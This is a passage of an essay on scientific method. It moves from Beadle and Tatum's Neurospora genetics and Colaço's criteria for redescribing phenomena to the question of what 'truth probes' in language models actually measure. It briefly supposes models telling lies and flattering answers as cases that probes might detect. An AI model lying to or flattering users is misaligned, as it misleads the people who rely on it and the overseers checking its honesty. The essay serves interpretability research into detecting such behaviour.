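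Beadle and the biochemist Edward Tatum then reversed the procedure. They chose known chemical reactions and searched for mutations that stopped them, instead of choosing a visible trait and searching for its chemistry. They worked with the bread mould *Neurospora*, which can make nearly everything it needs from sugar, salts and one vitamin. They damaged its genes with X-rays, grew the offspring on food rich in vitamins and amino acids, then moved samples to the simplest food. If a strain stopped growing, they added nutrients until it recovered, which showed what it could no longer make. They then crossed it with normal mould to check that a single gene was responsible. One of the first strains they reported, in 1941, could not make vitamin B6.

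Their work changed the question from how a gene produces a trait to which reaction a gene controls. The answer became known as "one gene, one enzyme" (an enzyme is a protein that speeds up a particular reaction). Eye colour was still a real trait, but several of these reactions produced it, so it was a poor guide to what any one gene did.

The new description also led to predictions that could have failed, whereas a vaguer one, such as "genes influence chemistry", would have fitted any result. If a mutation blocks one step in a chain of reactions, supplying any substance from after that step should restore growth, while supplying one from before it should not. In 1944, Adrian Srb and Norman Horowitz tested this on strains that needed the amino acid arginine. The mould converts ornithine into citrulline, and citrulline into arginine. The results fit the prediction, as some strains grew when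 given any of the three, some needed citrulline or arginine, and some grew only with arginine.

Independent evidence came from medicine. Beadle pointed out in his 1958 Nobel lecture that Archibald Garrod had reached very similar conclusions decades earlier from an inherited disease that darkens the urine. Researchers took about fifty years to confirm that the patients lacked a particular enzyme. Biologists also later narrowed "one gene, one enzyme", because some enzymes consist of several protein chains made by different genes.

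### A new mechanism is not always a new phenomenon

Bechtel and Richardson argue that learning how a phenomenon works can be a reason to redescribe it. Colaço (2020) sets a stricter standard in *Recharacterizing Scientific Phenomena*. A description of a phenomenon states its features and the conditions under which they occur. Researchers should change the description when they observe different features, or the same features under different conditions. If they find only an unexpected mechanism, they should suspend judgement and investigate further.

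Colaço's example is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of connections between neurons after stimulation. Terje Lømo first reported it in anaesthetised rabbits in 1966. When other researchers produced it in awake rabbits, they broadened the description, although nobody yet knew the mechanism. Researchers later found that similar effects in different parts of the brain depended on different receptors. This led them to look for other differences, and many concluded that there were several phenomena. They based this on differences in what triggered the effects and how strong they were, rather than on the receptors alone, because two mechanisms can have the same trigger and the same result.

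By this standard, truth directions that are at right angles for different tasks are a reason to investigate, but they don't show that the model has several kinds of truth. It is better evidence if a direction found on one task fails on another, because this shows that the directions classify statements differently. An intervention that changes the model's answers in one domain but not another would be better still, since it would show that the directions have different effects.

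Colaço's standard also helps determine which failures count against the truth account. Marks and Tegmark limited their claim to simple declarative statements. "Cairo is not in Peru" is such a statement, so a probe that labels it false contradicts the claim, at least for that probe and layer. The claim doesn't cover answers a model gives while playing a flat-earther, so a failure on those limits the probe's uses but doesn't refute the claim.

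Sometimes researchers should simply give up a claim. *Rip it up and start again* (Colaço, 2018) examines "memory transfer", the supposed transfer of memories from trained animals to untrained ones through material from their bodies. Scientists rejected it after failing to resolve problems with replication and confounding factors. Researchers should also give up the hope that logical consistency alone can identify truth, because Farquhar and colleagues proved that every yes-no property passes CCS's consistency test.

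### Four responses to a failed probe

Researchers who don't abandon the search for a truth representation have four options when a probe fails.

| Response | Diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the instrument | The training data or method was inadequate | Bürger and colleagues' classifier works on affirmative and negated statements |
| Look elsewhere in the network | The probe read the wrong layer or token | Poulis and colleagues' probes failed on negations in early layers but transferred in middle ones |
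| Split the target | One name covers several signals | Ying and colleagues argue for both broad and narrow truth directions |
| Redescribe the target | The probe detects something else | Cheang and colleagues conclude that error detectors mainly track whether a model is recalling information |

Each diagnosis leads to different predictions. Suppose a truth probe fails on flattering lies. If its training data were too narrow, a probe trained on more varied falsehoods should succeed on a kind of flattery absent from its training data. If the probe read the wrong layer or token, a probe trained on the same data at another layer or token should succeed. If there are two signals, researchers should be able to reduce flattery by changing one of them without affecting the model's judgements of plain facts. If the probe detects common belief, its scores should follow common belief among both honest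 and flattering answers.

Repairs and new locations can also succeed by luck when researchers try enough of them. On a test of 100 statements, a probe that guesses scores 50% on average, but the best of 60 independent guessing probes typically scores about 62%. The effect is smaller for 60 layers of one model because neighbouring layers contain similar information. Researchers can avoid the problem by using one set of statements to choose the layer and another to measure its accuracy.

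Even a successful fix to a probe changes the claim. If a new probe works where the old one failed, the model's activations contain the information, but the old probe still detected something else, and anyone who used it needs to know what that was.

### Tests for a new description

A good new description should predict failures other than those it was devised to explain. Marks and Tegmark proposed "close association" to explain failures on negated statements, but this description also predicts a high score for "Sydney is the capital of Australia", a false statement with no negation.

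The new description should also rule something out. The standpoint account rules out very little if researchers may choose the standpoint after seeing the scores. Suppose a probe classifies ten statements at random. The chance that its answers match a given character's beliefs on at least eight of them is 56/1,024, or about 5%. If researchers can choose the best match from 50 characters with unrelated beliefs, the chance rises to

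1 − (1 − 56/1,024)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.94

They therefore need to use only the text to decide whose standpoint applies. Similarly, those who claim that a probe measures the model's own belief need evidence of that belief beyond the probe's score.

Another test is whether the description fits the results of interventions as well as classification. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers can learn what each part of a mechanism contributes by altering one part at a time. But Bechtel and Richardson warn against inferring a part's function directly from the result, using an example from the psychologist Richard Gregory. If a radio hums after someone removes a resistor, it doesn't follow that the resistor's function was to suppress humming. Similarly, if intervening on a direction changes a model's verdict, that direction doesn't necessarily represent truth.

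A more specific intervention could help separate truth from common belief. Researchers would shift a model's activations while it processed "Reno is west of Los Angeles", then ask either "Is this true?" or "Do most people believe this?" A truth direction should mainly affect the answer to the first question, and a common-belief direction the answer to the second. The test would work only if the model normally answered the two questions differently.

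Finally, a new description should explain the probe's failures, not just add them to the old label as exceptions. "True and free of negation" doesn't explain why a probe fails on sentences with "not". It also wrongly predicts an AUROC of 0.5 on negated statements in the early layers that Poulis and colleagues studied, where the AUROC was close to 0. "Close association" does better because it predicts that the probe will rank false negated statements above true ones.

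The table applies these tests to the main accounts.

| Account | Prediction on new cases | What it rules out | Interventions | Awkward cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Transfer from numbers to Spanish words, which occurred | High scores for popular falsehoods | A direction from cities changed verdicts on Spanish words | Reversed scores in early layers |
| Likelihood of the wording | Reversal on negated statements, which occurred in early layers | One direction that works with and without "not", as later layers have | A direction from probable text changed verdicts, but only on affirmative statements | Success on negated statements in later layers |
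| Common belief | Errors on truths that most people reject, with few direct tests | Correct scores for those truths | Existing results fit this account as well as they fit truth | Sums that nobody has considered |
| Model belief | High scores for implanted falsehoods, which occurred | Little, unless researchers measure the belief separately | Steering along probe directions changed models' behaviour | High scores for prompted claims that models soon gave up |
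| Standpoint | Scores that follow the speaker, which occurred in long conversations | Little, unless the text fixes the standpoint | Copied activations changed whose view a model reported, but no truth probe was involved | Historical roles that barely changed the scores |

Some cases that don't fit a description damage it more than others. Any success on negated statements contradicts the wording account. A defender of the model-belief account can reasonably say that a model briefly believed a prompted claim, but must then specify how long a belief has to last. Otherwise the account could explain the result whether the model keeps the claim or drops it.

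The timing of a restriction matters too. If researchers say beforehand that a probe covers only simple facts in middle layers, they have made a narrower, testable claim. If they exclude early layers only after the probe fails there, they need new data to show that the restriction isn't just an excuse.

### Can "truth" remain as a label?

Someone could accept all these tests and still call the direction a truth direction, meaning only that it separates true statements from false ones under stated conditions. Physical instruments also measure things indirectly. Doctors say that a pulse oximeter measures blood oxygen, although it estimates this from how much red and infrared light the blood in a finger absorbs. They say so even though the device can give a falsely normal reading after carbon monoxide poisoning, because blood carrying carbon monoxide absorbs red light much as oxygen-rich blood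 does.

Changing the name to "consensus direction" would replace one unproven interpretation with another, while "truth" at least describes the labels that researchers used. This is a good reason to keep "truth" in a paper that states its conditions clearly.

But doctors understand the oximeter better than researchers understand truth probes. Doctors know what the device responds to, so they can predict that carbon monoxide will mislead it, and they can check its readings with a blood test. Researchers don't yet know which property a truth probe responds to, so they have much less basis for predicting where it will fail next, and they can check its scores only on statements they can verify by other means.

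People outside the research may also infer more from the word "truth" than the evidence supports, for example that a low score means the model lied. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 80 are honest mistakes and 20 are lies. A perfect truth probe would flag all 100 false answers, 80 of them honest mistakes. A perfect probe for the model's beliefs would flag only the 20 lies. A probe for common belief would miss any lie that repeated a popular misconception and flag correct answers that most people reject.

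Writers can check whether they are relying on the label "truth probe" by replacing it with a description of the measurement. For example, "The model's answer scored low on a truth probe" sounds like an accusation, but "The answer scored low on a direction that separates true from false statements about cities" makes it clear that calling the answer a lie would require more evidence, including evidence that the model believed something else.

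The name can also influence which data researchers collect. In *Carving joints into nature*, Dubova and Goldstone argue that scientists tend to measure the dimensions their concepts make relevant more accurately than other dimensions. Datasets for truth probes fit this pattern, since they carefully record whether each statement is true but rarely how many people believe it. Recording both would make it easier to test whether the name is right.
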